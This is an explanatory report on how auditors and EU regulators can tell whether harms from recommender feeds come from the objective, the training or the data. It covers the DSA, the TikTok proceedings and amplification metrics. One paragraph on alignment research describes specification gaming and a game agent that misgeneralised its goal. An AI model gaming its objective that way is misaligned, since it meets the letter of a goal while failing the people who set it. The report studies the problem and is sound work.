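# Finding the cause of harm in audits of deployed recommender systems: the objective, the training or the data

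## How a feed is ranked and where a harm can come from

A recommender system, or recommender, is the software that selects and orders what a person sees in an online feed. TikTok, YouTube, Facebook, X and Reddit each run one. Its main component is a machine-learning model trained on records of past behaviour to estimate how a given person will react to a given post or video. A formula then uses those estimates to set the order of the feed.

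Such feeds sometimes keep serving people material that harms them, like self-harm videos or abuse of a minority. Outside auditors can often establish that this happens, but explaining it is harder because different faults can produce the same feed. *Fixing Recommender Systems*, a 2023 civil-society briefing from People vs Big Tech, blamed poor data access for the continuing dispute over whether the harms come from the design of recommenders or from ordinary human behaviour. The answer may well differ between feeds, and finding it for a particular feed requires some knowledge of how that feed works.

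### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared the five platforms above and found that all five use the same three stages. The platform gathers an inventory of candidates, ranks them, and assembles a feed from the ranking. It does its logging and retraining after the person has scrolled past.

No platform can score everything it hosts for every visitor, so it first makes a shortlist. Li and Gao (2026, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*) used code that X has published to put its shortlist at about 1,500 posts per request, roughly half of them from accounts the person follows. For its shortlist, TikTok looks for videos that resemble ones the person has already watched. A post or video left off the shortlist cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have scored.

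A model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this person will like it, repost it, reply to it, watch it, or react against it. The platform adds these estimates into one score:

S = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of action k, and wₖ is the scoring weight, which sets how much that action counts. In 2023 X's weights included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. In an invented example, a cooking video has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. A clip of two people shouting at each other has chances of 4%, 1% and 3% for the same actions, and scores 0.435. The shouting clip ranks higher, although viewers are less likely to like it. With the reply weight of 5 that X published in August 2026, the scores become 0.12 and 0.18, so the gap is smaller but the order is the same.

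Li and Gao distinguish estimating pₖ, which is a forecasting task, from choosing wₖ, which is a judgement that the platform makes. Only the forecast can be inaccurate, but a weight can still reward something that people would be better off without.

After scoring posts, the platform filters some out, spaces out those by the same creator and inserts advertisements. Staff can also intervene by hand. Leaked TikTok documents describe a "heating" feature that pushes chosen videos into feeds until they reach a certain number of views. An auditor who studies only the scoring formula will miss these steps.

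The person now sees the feed, and the app records how they respond. These recorded actions, from likes and replies to seconds of watch time, are called engagement. TikTok shows one video at a time, so each swipe records how long the person watched. The company then retrains the model on these records. The problem, as Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) point out in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, is that the model learns only from reactions to its own earlier recommendations, because items it didn't recommend get no reactions.

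### Where a harm can enter

The objective is what the scoring rule, the weights and the prediction targets together direct the recommender to maximise. Objective misspecification is a fault in the objective that would cause the harm even with perfect training and data. For example, a video feed that maximises watch time serves crash footage because people keep watching it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates the problem with social media. Disinformation and extremist content seem to keep some groups of users on a site for longer, so a model that maximises time on site learns to serve it to them, even though the target looks innocuous.

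An engagement objective is not necessarily faulty. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, a researcher on feed ranking, argued that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. An auditor who finds the word "engagement" in a company document therefore still has to connect the objective to the particular harm.

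A learning artifact is a harmful pattern that the objective does not call for. It can come from training dynamics, the way a model changes as the company trains and retrains it. For example, two copies of a video model can learn from identical logs with different random starting values, and only one of them sends extreme-diet clips to new teenage accounts. It can also come from logged-data bias, a distortion in the platform's records. If a feed has offered teenagers little except stunt clips, the logs contain no evidence that they would have watched anything else. Edelson and her co-authors describe a common case, popularity bias, in which material with broad appeal collects more clicks and views and so gives the recommender more evidence for promoting it, whatever the system's builders intended.

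Problems with the objective and problems with the data are easy to confuse, partly because engineers use "bias" for both. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) applies the word to distortions in data, in models and in results. Watch time is the standard example. Long videos accumulate more of it whether or not anyone enjoys them, so models that learn from raw watch time recommend too many long videos, according to *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025). *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a study of YouTube Shorts, reports that counting the fraction of each video watched can favour short ones instead. Where raw watch time is the target, the fault is in the objective, because even a perfectly accurate log would favour long videos, though both papers treat the effect of video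 length as a distortion in the feedback. Satisfaction surveys are a clearer case of bias in the logged data, because the question is right but the people who answer are few and unrepresentative.

Outside auditors cannot always identify the cause of a harm. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok, found that engaging with mental-health videos rapidly filled the feed with more of them, whether the first searches had expressed distress or asked for help. The feed mixed supportive videos with potentially harmful ones. Viewing records don't show why someone watched a video. Whether that is a gap in the data or a badly chosen target depends on what TikTok meant the model to predict, which auditors cannot determine from the feed alone.

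Other causes lie outside the recommender. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes recommendation as a kind of market in which users, content providers and the system's designer each have their own aims. A bad feed may result from user demand, as when someone searches for street fights and watches them repeatedly. It may also result from the supply of content. During a craze for dangerous stunts, even a random selection of new uploads would include many of them.

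Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, measured how much user demand matters on an Indian app that resembles TikTok. About 2 million users received randomly chosen posts while 6 million kept the personalised feed. Over a month, views of toxic posts (here, abuse of minority groups) fell by 27%, so the ranking had been contributing. Time on the app fell by 35%. Users who saw a toxic post became 18% more likely to share it, which suggests some demand that the feed had not created. Users who had viewed the most toxic posts beforehand saw 49% fewer, whereas those who had viewed the least saw about three more a month because personalisation had been limiting their exposure. Kalra's averages imply that toxic posts fell from roughly 7.7% of all posts viewed to 6.5%. Much of the exposure would therefore have occurred even with random selection, which points to the supply of toxic posts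 on the app.

The effect of supply is hard to isolate because supply can change at the same time as the ranking. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran simulated teenage accounts on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai. For one account, the share of potentially harmful videos dropped from 14.64% in July 2025 to 2.90% in October, after a nationwide crackdown in September. Creators may have stopped uploading such videos, or the platforms may have changed what they recommended, and tracking two accounts cannot show which. Even when the supply of harmful posts is large, the recommender may be partly responsible, since creators make more of what the ranking rewards. One mechanism People vs Big Tech suspected is that giving reach to whoever provokes the strongest reactions skews the available posts towards the divisive.

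Finally, the harm may be partly or wholly an audit artifact, a finding that the auditor's own method produced. For example, an automated account that plays every violent clip to the end will get a feed that few real viewers get. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes an "amplification paradox": audits suggest that recommenders promote extreme content, while data on real users show that they rarely watch it unless it already suits their preferences. Labelling errors can also produce an artifact. The classifier that Zhou and colleagues used to count harmful videos wrongly flagged 3.43% of the harmless ones in its test set. At that error rate, false alarms alone could account for the whole 2.90% found in October. The real false-alarm rate was probably lower, as the same study counted no harmful videos among 5,863 from Douyin's restricted mode for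 minors, but when a harm is rare, even a small error rate can account for much of the count.

### Four versions of the goal

Much of the confusion about the objective comes from using the word "objective" for several things. Rudner and Toner distinguish an ideal specification (what the designer wants), a design specification (the proxy the designer builds in) and a revealed specification (what the system does in use). For an audit, it helps to add what the company tells the public, and to separate the pattern inside the model from the system's behaviour, which filters and users also shape. The table shows the four versions for an imaginary video app, with a name for each gap.

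| Version | In the imaginary app | Gap to the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Viewers stay for years and advertisers pay | Disclosure gap |
| Stated objective | Show people videos they will value | Proxy gap |
| Objective in the code | Maximise predicted watch time plus a bonus for predicted shares | Learning gap |
| Learned pattern | Give new teenage accounts stunt clips | |

Some proxy gap is normal because, as Edelson and her co-authors observe, nobody can directly measure whether a person finds a video interesting, so companies substitute something they can count. YouTube says it aims for "valued watchtime", which combines a prediction of viewing time with an estimate of how much the person will value the video. TikTok uses time spent. Objective misspecification is a fault in the coded objective, and it can come from a poor proxy or from an intention that was harmful from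 the start. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. A regulator therefore judges the coded objective by its effects on people, whatever the company intended.

Learning gaps are just as normal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, set out the standard decomposition. Let L measure how badly a model does on the real-world version of its objective. Then

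L(trained model) − L(best possible model) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because no model of finite size can represent every pattern. Estimation error, which includes logged-data bias, arises because the training data are a limited and often skewed sample of the world. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it reaches the best available solution. In practice, every recommender has all three errors and so falls short of its coded objective. To attribute a harm to learning, an auditor must therefore show that the shortfall produces the harm, not only that it exists.

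Research on AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people mean them to have, makes the same distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" for a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and "goal misgeneralisation" for a wrong lesson that a model draws from its training data. Misspecification leads to what Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming, behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without the intended outcome. The report's example of misgeneralisation is a game-playing agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward was sound, but "get the coin" and "go to that spot" earned identical rewards until the coin was moved. An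 auditor of a live feed faces the same difficulty and usually can't run a test that would separate the two explanations.

### Why the cause decides the remedy

An audit that finds harm normally leads to a demand for change, and the appropriate change depends on the cause.

| Cause | Remedy that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Objective misspecification | Change the scoring rule, its weights or its prediction targets |
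| Training dynamics | Change how the model retrains, and compare several training runs |
| Logged-data bias | Correct the logs, or gather reactions to randomly chosen items |
| User demand | Give users controls and help in using them |
| Content supply | Moderate uploads, or change what creators gain from them |
| Audit artifact | Measure again with a better method |

A fix aimed at the wrong cause can leave the harm in place or make it worse. If the objective rewards the wrong action, cleaner logs will only make the model better at predicting that action. Changing the weights the objective gives to each predicted action won't correct predictions that are skewed because the logs are.

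A company can diagnose a harm correctly and still adjust the wrong part of the ranking system. Li and Gao rebuilt X's scoring and simulated the spread of posts that link to low-credibility websites. Changing the weights barely reduced the extra exposure of those posts, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce it. In a weighted sum, many predicted likes can always make up for missing replies, whatever the weights. This result comes from a simulation, not X's live service, but it suggests that adjusting the weights should not be the default remedy. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a similar contrast among real users. Some re-ranked feeds lowered political polarisation, while Meta's 2020 trials of chronological feeds and limited resharing did not, most likely because the algorithms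 were different.

Changing the target helped with the watch-time problem. Liu and colleagues replaced raw seconds with a rank among everyone who had watched the same video, so 40 seconds counts as strong interest if most viewers left after ten. Chang and colleagues' model separated out the watch time that video length, session context and personal habit could predict, and ranked videos by an estimate built from the remainder. In live tests on YouTube Shorts, a main measure of viewers' enjoyment rose by 2.67%. Both papers are part of the debiasing literature, but in this report's terms their methods change the objective.

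Repairs to data and training can also stop working over time. Stoecker and colleagues cite simulations in which corrections worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining. They also cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies had tested their methods offline without updating the model. A single before-and-after comparison does not show that a company's fix will last.

When users' own demand drives the harm, changing the ranking has a limited effect. Kalra estimated that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces the sharing of them by only 0.16%, and the most affected users moved to other apps. User controls can also fall short because many young people don't use them. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the youth modes on Douyin and Kwai let through no harmful videos, but only 41.5% of 12- and 13-year-olds and 30.6% of 16- and 17-year-olds in their survey used such a mode. Most of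 the others knew about it but thought it unnecessary or dull.

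## What European law requires to be shown and which data it opens

A regulator has to establish that a platform broke a rule before it can make the platform change its recommender. In the European Union, most of the relevant rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022). Its strictest duties fall on very large online platforms, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission enforces these duties with help from a regulator in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator.

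The duties mostly concern what a platform discloses, assesses and repairs, so the Commission can prove a breach without knowing whether a harm came from the objective, the training or the data. But the cause matters once the Commission has to say what the platform should change.

### What counts as a breach

| Article | Duty | What shows a breach | Is proof of the harm's cause needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
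| 27 | Publish the recommender's main parameters | The terms and conditions omit or misdescribe a parameter | No |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year | The platform skipped a risk or barely analysed it | No, but the platform has to analyse the cause itself |
| 35 | Reduce those risks | The platform's measures don't work | Only proof that the measures fail |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | There is no audit, or the platform obstructed it | No |
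| 38 | Offer a feed without profiling | There is no such feed | No |

Article 27 applies to smaller platforms too. It requires a platform's terms and conditions to set out the most significant criteria for what a person sees, and the reasons for their relative importance. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples. A platform can probably comply by writing that watch time counts for more than likes, without publishing a weight for either. Auditors therefore learn the platform's stated objective from its terms, but need other evidence to find the objective it coded.

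Article 38 gives auditors a rough comparison by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. If stunt clips fill both versions of a video feed, personalisation can't be the whole explanation. But the platform chooses how to rank the alternative, and a list of the country's most popular videos would still rank the most-viewed clips highest. The alternative feed is a weaker baseline than the randomly chosen posts in Kalra's experiment, and people who switch to it also differ from people who don't.

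Article 34 matters most for attribution. Its first paragraph requires platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, whether they come from the design or functioning of the service or from how people use it. This covers nearly every cause from the scoring rule to user demand, but does not require anyone to divide the harm among them. Article 34(2) also requires platforms to consider "whether and how" certain factors, including recommender design and data practices, influence each risk.

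The word "how" requires the platform to give a causal explanation. Suppose a video company writes in its risk report that its feed may narrow what people see, but doesn't explain why. The Commission can show that the company never checked whether the narrowing comes from a watch-time target or from lopsided logs, without having to find the cause itself. For this reason, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) call these obligations "process-oriented" in *Measuring Risk*, which compares EU risk reports with documents from American lawsuits.

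Under Article 35, measures against a risk must be reasonable, proportionate, effective and tailored to the risk the platform identified. Here the Commission needs evidence of cause and effect, but only about the measure. For example, it might show that a feed barely changes after someone taps "not interested", without explaining why the feed was harmful. The word "tailored" arguably makes the cause of the harm relevant too, because a measure that addresses the wrong fault is hard to call tailored. Under Recital 94, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, platforms should adjust the design of their recommenders where necessary.

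Some lawyers think these duties are too vague to enforce fairly. The law firm Slaughter and May argues that a regulated company should know with reasonable certainty how to comply. It points out that the DSA mentions addictive design only in the recitals, which have no formal legal force. *Making systemic risk assessments work*, an academic article, also calls the definitions of risks and measures vague. This objection seems stronger against a case about infinite scroll than against one about ranking, since Article 34(2) names recommender design. But Article 34(2) doesn't specify how many similar videos in a row are too many.

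### The TikTok case

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. It has since issued five sets of preliminary findings, according to *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. A preliminary finding is the Commission's provisional view that a company has broken the law, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. Two of the five sets concern the design of the feed.

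In February 2026 the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender together. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thought the screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and the parental controls required too much time and skill. It relied on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to information requests, along with published research and interviews with experts.

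That evidence can support a finding of poor assessment and weak measures. It is much less useful for identifying the cause of harm, because the Commission treated four features together and published no estimate of the recommender's separate contribution. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

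The European Commission's findings of 6 November 2026 are about TikTok's recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever type of video a person interacts with. The Commission considers this harmful when the feed keeps showing videos about sadness, isolation or body image. It provisionally finds that TikTok neither assessed the risk properly, as Article 34 requires, nor took effective measures under Article 35.

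*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, investigators deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. One example was the "what I eat in a day" trend. A single such video may be harmless, but officials were concerned about chains of hundreds or even thousands. Because investigators chose permitted videos, TikTok can't blame the problem on forbidden ones that its moderators missed.

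The officials said they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. Psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists helped them analyse about 20,000 videos. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is reasonable for a breach of Article 35, because if "not interested" stops working after a while, as the Commission maintains, the button is a weak control whatever the code looks like. But outsiders cannot check secret tests for audit artifacts. If the Commission used automated accounts, for instance, they cannot tell whether those accounts behaved like real viewers. Amnesty International's own published research on TikTok reached similar conclusions to the Commission's.

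The cause of harm starts to matter when the Commission proposes remedies. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the full press release, in which the Commission says it wants TikTok to rely more on people's explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. One reason it gives is that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a person's choice to see less of something. That is a claim about the objective, and removing viewing time will help only to the extent that the claim is right.

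A hypothetical teenager watches diet videos to the end and also likes them. If TikTok's shortlist for this teenager is mostly diet videos, removing viewing time from the score will reorder the videos without replacing them. The teenager's likes would also still raise the scores of diet videos.

"Indicator" is ambiguous as well. Viewing time can be a target that the model learns to predict and that raises an item's score, in which case dropping it changes the objective. It can also be an input from which the model infers someone's interests, and dropping that changes the data. A company could do either and claim to have complied. The Commission may well have internal documents that settle which use matters, but it has not published them.

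TikTok appears to dispute the mechanism. A spokesperson said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted the platform's architecture, but did not say how. If the case reaches a final decision and then a court, TikTok could argue that a ban on viewing time is disproportionate because the harm has another cause. The Commission would then need better evidence of the cause than it needed to find a breach.

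#### TikTok's 2025 risk report

TikTok's risk report for 2025 acknowledges the risk of repeated similar videos but leaves it largely unanalysed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reviews the relevant chapters. TikTok calls such videos "Concentrated Content" and accepts that they may affect wellbeing even when each one follows TikTok's rules. It groups them with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks".

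TikTok gives the whole category one set of ratings. It judged severity medium-high and probability likely, which gave an inherent risk of medium-high, and lowered this to medium after mitigation. A reader can't tell how much of the rating or the reduction relates to the recommender. Isola also found little information on what TikTok shows people after a first viewing, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

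TikTok's main measure against rabbit holes is "dispersion", which uses models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on permitted but potentially troubling themes. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. To support the lower rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its rules. Isola's central criticism is that these are different videos from the ones dispersion covers. If 30 of a person's last 100 recommendations were permitted videos about dieting, that person would still have seen all 30 even if TikTok had deleted every forbidden video on the app.

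The removal figures are hard to interpret because a rise could mean better moderation or more harmful uploads. Chapman and Steinberg quote two such figures, covering the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. After user reports, TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords as of March 2025. That figure measures adoption but doesn't show whether their feeds changed.

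TikTok probably has better evidence. Martin, citing Bloomberg's account of an internal review, reports that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. US senators demanded answers because the group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide. If TikTok assigned people to the group at random, comparing them with other users would show how far the changes reduced repeated exposure, which is the kind of effect Article 35 concerns.

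Documents from American lawsuits also show that TikTok has measured such effects. According to filings that Chapman and Steinberg reviewed, its leadership would accept new screen-time tools only if they reduced time spent on the app by no more than 5%. For teenagers at the 90th percentile of use, who spent about 242 minutes a day on the app, 5% is 12 minutes. In TikTok's controlled tests, the tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. The documents come mainly from the plaintiffs' side, some are several years old, and they have so far revealed little about the recommender. But they make it hard to argue that a platform can describe its safety measures but cannot measure their effects.

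#### Where the case stands

As of 16 November 2026, TikTok still had to give the Commission a formal response, according to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026). The Commission had not made a final decision by early December. If it confirms its view after consulting the European Board for Digital Services, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. It could also order interim measures sooner if it saw a risk of serious harm to users. A parallel inquiry into rabbit holes on Instagram, open since May 2024, has not yet produced preliminary findings.

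Dittmer argues that the DSA leaves regulators to prove non-compliance without clear standards, and wants binding design rules that companies must show they meet. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would partly do this by barring platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A regulator would then only have to establish which signals the recommender uses. But a platform could comply and still have a harmful feed if the fault was in its logs or its training.

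### Audits and official reviews

Article 37 makes very large platforms pay an independent firm to audit their compliance every year. In principle, the auditors are well placed to look for causes, because the Commission's 2024 audit rules entitle them to a description of the platform's internal controls, with all present and historical measurements and the benchmarks it uses. The rules also entitle them to information about who makes decisions, which IT systems are involved and where the data come from.

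The first audits made little visible use of this access. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that platforms and auditors used different approaches and reported few metrics and little data. This makes it hard to compare audits or to judge how thoroughly an auditor examined a recommender. Under Article 37, an auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform met each obligation, and a platform can pass or fail without anyone explaining what caused a harm.

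In *Auditing recommender systems*, published by the European technology-policy think tank interface, Anna-Katharina Meßmer and Martin Degeling proposed a more structured method. The auditor studies the platform and consults the people affected, then writes risk scenarios that describe specific ways the recommender could cause harm. The auditor then chooses measurements for the most important scenarios and evaluates the results. The final report should allow others to reproduce the work and should recommend mitigation measures.

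A scenario for a video app might be that a 14-year-old who watches five diet videos will, within an hour, get a feed in which most videos are about dieting. An auditor can test that, whereas "online engagement risks" is too vague to test. But the scenario only describes exposure. To find a cause, the auditor would have to add scenarios whose outcomes depend on the fault, for example by predicting what happens when the same teenager turns profiling off.

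The European Board for Digital Services, where the national coordinators sit, publishes a yearly overview of the main systemic risks and of what platforms do about them. Recommenders came up repeatedly in the first overview, according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing what an EU report says about systemic risks*. Both companies and civil-society groups had raised the concern that these systems could promote harmful or illegal content to increase engagement. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* reports that the Board nonetheless considered the platforms' measures to be proving effective.

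There is reason to doubt that conclusion. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critical review of the Board's first report, calls the report largely "a descriptive compilation of outputs" and criticises how it uses and documents its sources. The Commission's findings against TikTok are also hard to reconcile with a general verdict of effectiveness. The platforms published a second round of risk reports in November 2025. *From First to Second Iteration*, a civil-society assessment by Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change in how the platforms treat risks to civic debate and elections.

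### Legal routes to the data

The published reports are thus a poor basis for identifying the cause of harm, and an investigator will usually need the platform's own data. The DSA provides several ways to get it.

| Route | Who can use it | What it opens | What it can help to separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40(12) | Qualifying researchers | Publicly accessible data | Content supply from ranking, when combined with records of feeds |
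| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Non-public data named in an approved request | User demand, ranking and logged-data bias |
| Article 40(3) | The Commission and the coordinator where the platform is based | Explanations of the recommender's design, logic, functioning and testing | The coded objective from the stated one |
| Article 72 | The Commission | Databases and algorithms, with explanations | Potentially all of the causes inside the recommender |

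#### Researchers' access

Platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. The European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025) lists the conditions. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. They can use public data to estimate supply. For example, they might find that 2% of new videos on an app are dangerous stunts, but they couldn't tell from public data if stunts made up 20% of what 14-year-olds see, because feeds are private.

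A researcher needs vetting under Article 40(4) to access private data. *The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* explains that before the DSA, platforms had no legal obligation to share information they preferred to withhold. Now academics and other researchers at research institutions can apply to a Digital Services Coordinator. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* states that the coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision. That country is Ireland for TikTok, Meta, YouTube and X.

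The Commission set out the detailed procedure in a delegated act, a set of implementing rules that it adopted in July 2025 and that took effect on 29 October. Its preamble gives examples of data that researchers could request, including records of what individual users were shown and how they engaged with it, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives two randomly chosen groups different versions of its product and compares what they do.

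All of these can help auditors find the cause of a harm. An exposure history shows whether someone ignored a video or the app never offered it, which a log of clicks alone can't show. An A/B test in which the company changed only the weight on watch time would come close to isolating the effect of that part of the objective. However, the coordinator has 80 working days to decide on a complete application, so one filed on the first day could have waited until late February 2026. The platform can then ask for changes to the request on grounds of security or trade secrets, but it has to propose another way of meeting the need.

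Companies and researchers disagree about how precise a data request must be. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, describes companies' fear of "fishing expeditions", meaning broad or speculative requests with no clear research objective. Researchers reply that if they have to specify everything in advance, they will miss risks that nobody yet understands. Attribution makes this especially difficult, because researchers who do not know the cause of a harm do not know which logs to request. The delegated act helps a little by requiring platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold.

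Enforcement so far has concentrated on public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had made access too burdensome for researchers. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. One of the three grounds was that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly through terms that forbade them to collect it independently. The other two were X's misleading blue checkmark and its defective advertising archive, and none of the three required proof that X's feed had harmed anyone.

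#### Regulators' access

Regulators can obtain more information than researchers can. Under Article 40(3), a platform must, on request, explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. *DSA Recital 96* mentions that regulators may require data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of these systems. An explanation of the design can establish what a company intended, but test results may be the most valuable part because they can show what happened when the company changed something.

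An explanation is still the company's own account. Under Article 72, the Commission can check it by ordering access to databases and algorithms, and can appoint outside experts to help. It can also order a platform to keep documents. In January 2025 it told X to preserve internal records about changes to its recommender for the rest of that year. Platforms constantly retrain and adjust their systems, so if nobody keeps the old model, weights and logs, an investigator a year later may be unable to reconstruct the version that did the harm. X's published code doesn't solve this problem because it leaves out parts that an auditor would need.

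Even these powers may not be enough to identify every cause. Article 72 covers access and explanations but does not mention ordering a platform to run new experiments or train the same model several times. The Commission might have to rely on the platform's cooperation, or on tests the company had already done, to find out whether a harmful pattern was a chance result of one training run. The Commission has asked TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, but Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that the press release does not specify what the tests should involve. The group would prefer an independent audit with published results.

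#### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 also relies on risk assessments, but its regulator, Ofcom, has been more specific about children's feeds. Ofcom's codes, in force since July 2025, recommend that riskier services keep material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations. They also recommend giving less prominence to some other material, including content that shames people for their bodies. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the duties they cover. Ofcom can therefore build much of a case by showing that such material keeps appearing in children's feeds and that the company has no adequate alternative safeguard, without tracing the material to a cause. Ofcom can also require a company to demonstrate its algorithms or run tests while officials watch remotely, a power better suited to attribution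 than the wording of Article 72. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Outside researchers are worse off than in the EU, because the Act gave them no right to platforms' data and a 2025 law only empowered ministers to create one through regulations.

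## Setting up the question so that the causes can be told apart

Before looking for a cause, an auditor has to turn a complaint such as "this app is bad for teenagers" into a number that would rise or fall if someone changed the recommender.

### From a complaint to a number

The risk scenarios that interface recommends are a good start. Each one specifies the affected people, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the platform's role in it and the wider effect on society. In one example, TikTok's For You feed shows too many videos about self-harm to someone in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis. "Too many" still needs a number and a comparison.

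The auditor therefore has to fix an outcome, a population, a period and a baseline. For an imaginary video app that serves dangerous stunt clips to children, the choices might look like this:

| Choice | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Lots of stunt clips | Dangerous-stunt clips as a share of all videos that stay on screen for at least a second |
| Population | Teenagers | Irish accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds, opened in the past 30 days |
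| Period | Recently | 1 to 28 March |
| Baseline | More than there should be | The same accounts' feeds with one part of the recommender changed |

An audit should measure what people saw, because a recommender's internal scores are a poor guide to exposure. The code Twitter released in 2023 showed that its ranking formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Arvind Narayanan warned in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that this did not mean two to four times the reach. Reach also depends on how users respond and how the recommender then adjusts to those responses, so the actual increase could be smaller or larger.

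The result also depends on how the auditor averages over the population. Suppose one teenager watches 900 videos in March, including 180 stunt clips, and nine others each watch 100, including two stunt clips. Stunt clips then make up 11% of all views but only 3.8% of the average teenager's feed. The 3.8% figure gives every teenager equal weight, while the 11% figure is closer to what the app serves in total. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, averages within each account first so that the most active accounts don't dominate.

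The supply of videos and the platform's rules should stay roughly constant during the period studied, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of the months before and after the Chinese crackdown.

### Measuring amplification

Researchers usually express the difference between a ranked feed and a baseline as amplification. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) defined it using an experiment that Twitter had run since 2016. When Twitter introduced its personalised timeline, it kept a random 1% of users on a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers compared this control group with a sample of users with the ranked feed. They counted a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second.

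For a set of posts T, an audience U and a fixed period such as a day:

Reach amplification = (share of ranked-feed users in U who saw at least one post from T ÷ share of baseline users in U who saw at least one) − 1

A value of 0% means that users of the two feeds were equally likely to see something from T, and 50% means that users of the ranked feed were one and a half times as likely to see it.

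Reach ignores repetition, since a person who sees one diet video counts the same as a person who sees forty. *Auditing the audits*, a study that simulated a Twitter-like platform, therefore added a second measure:

Impression amplification = (number of times posts from T appeared in ranked feeds ÷ number of times they appeared in baseline feeds) − 1

The simulation gave each user both feeds at the same length, so the raw counts were comparable. If real people scroll further in one feed than in the other, an auditor should divide each count by the number of posts shown in that feed before comparing them.

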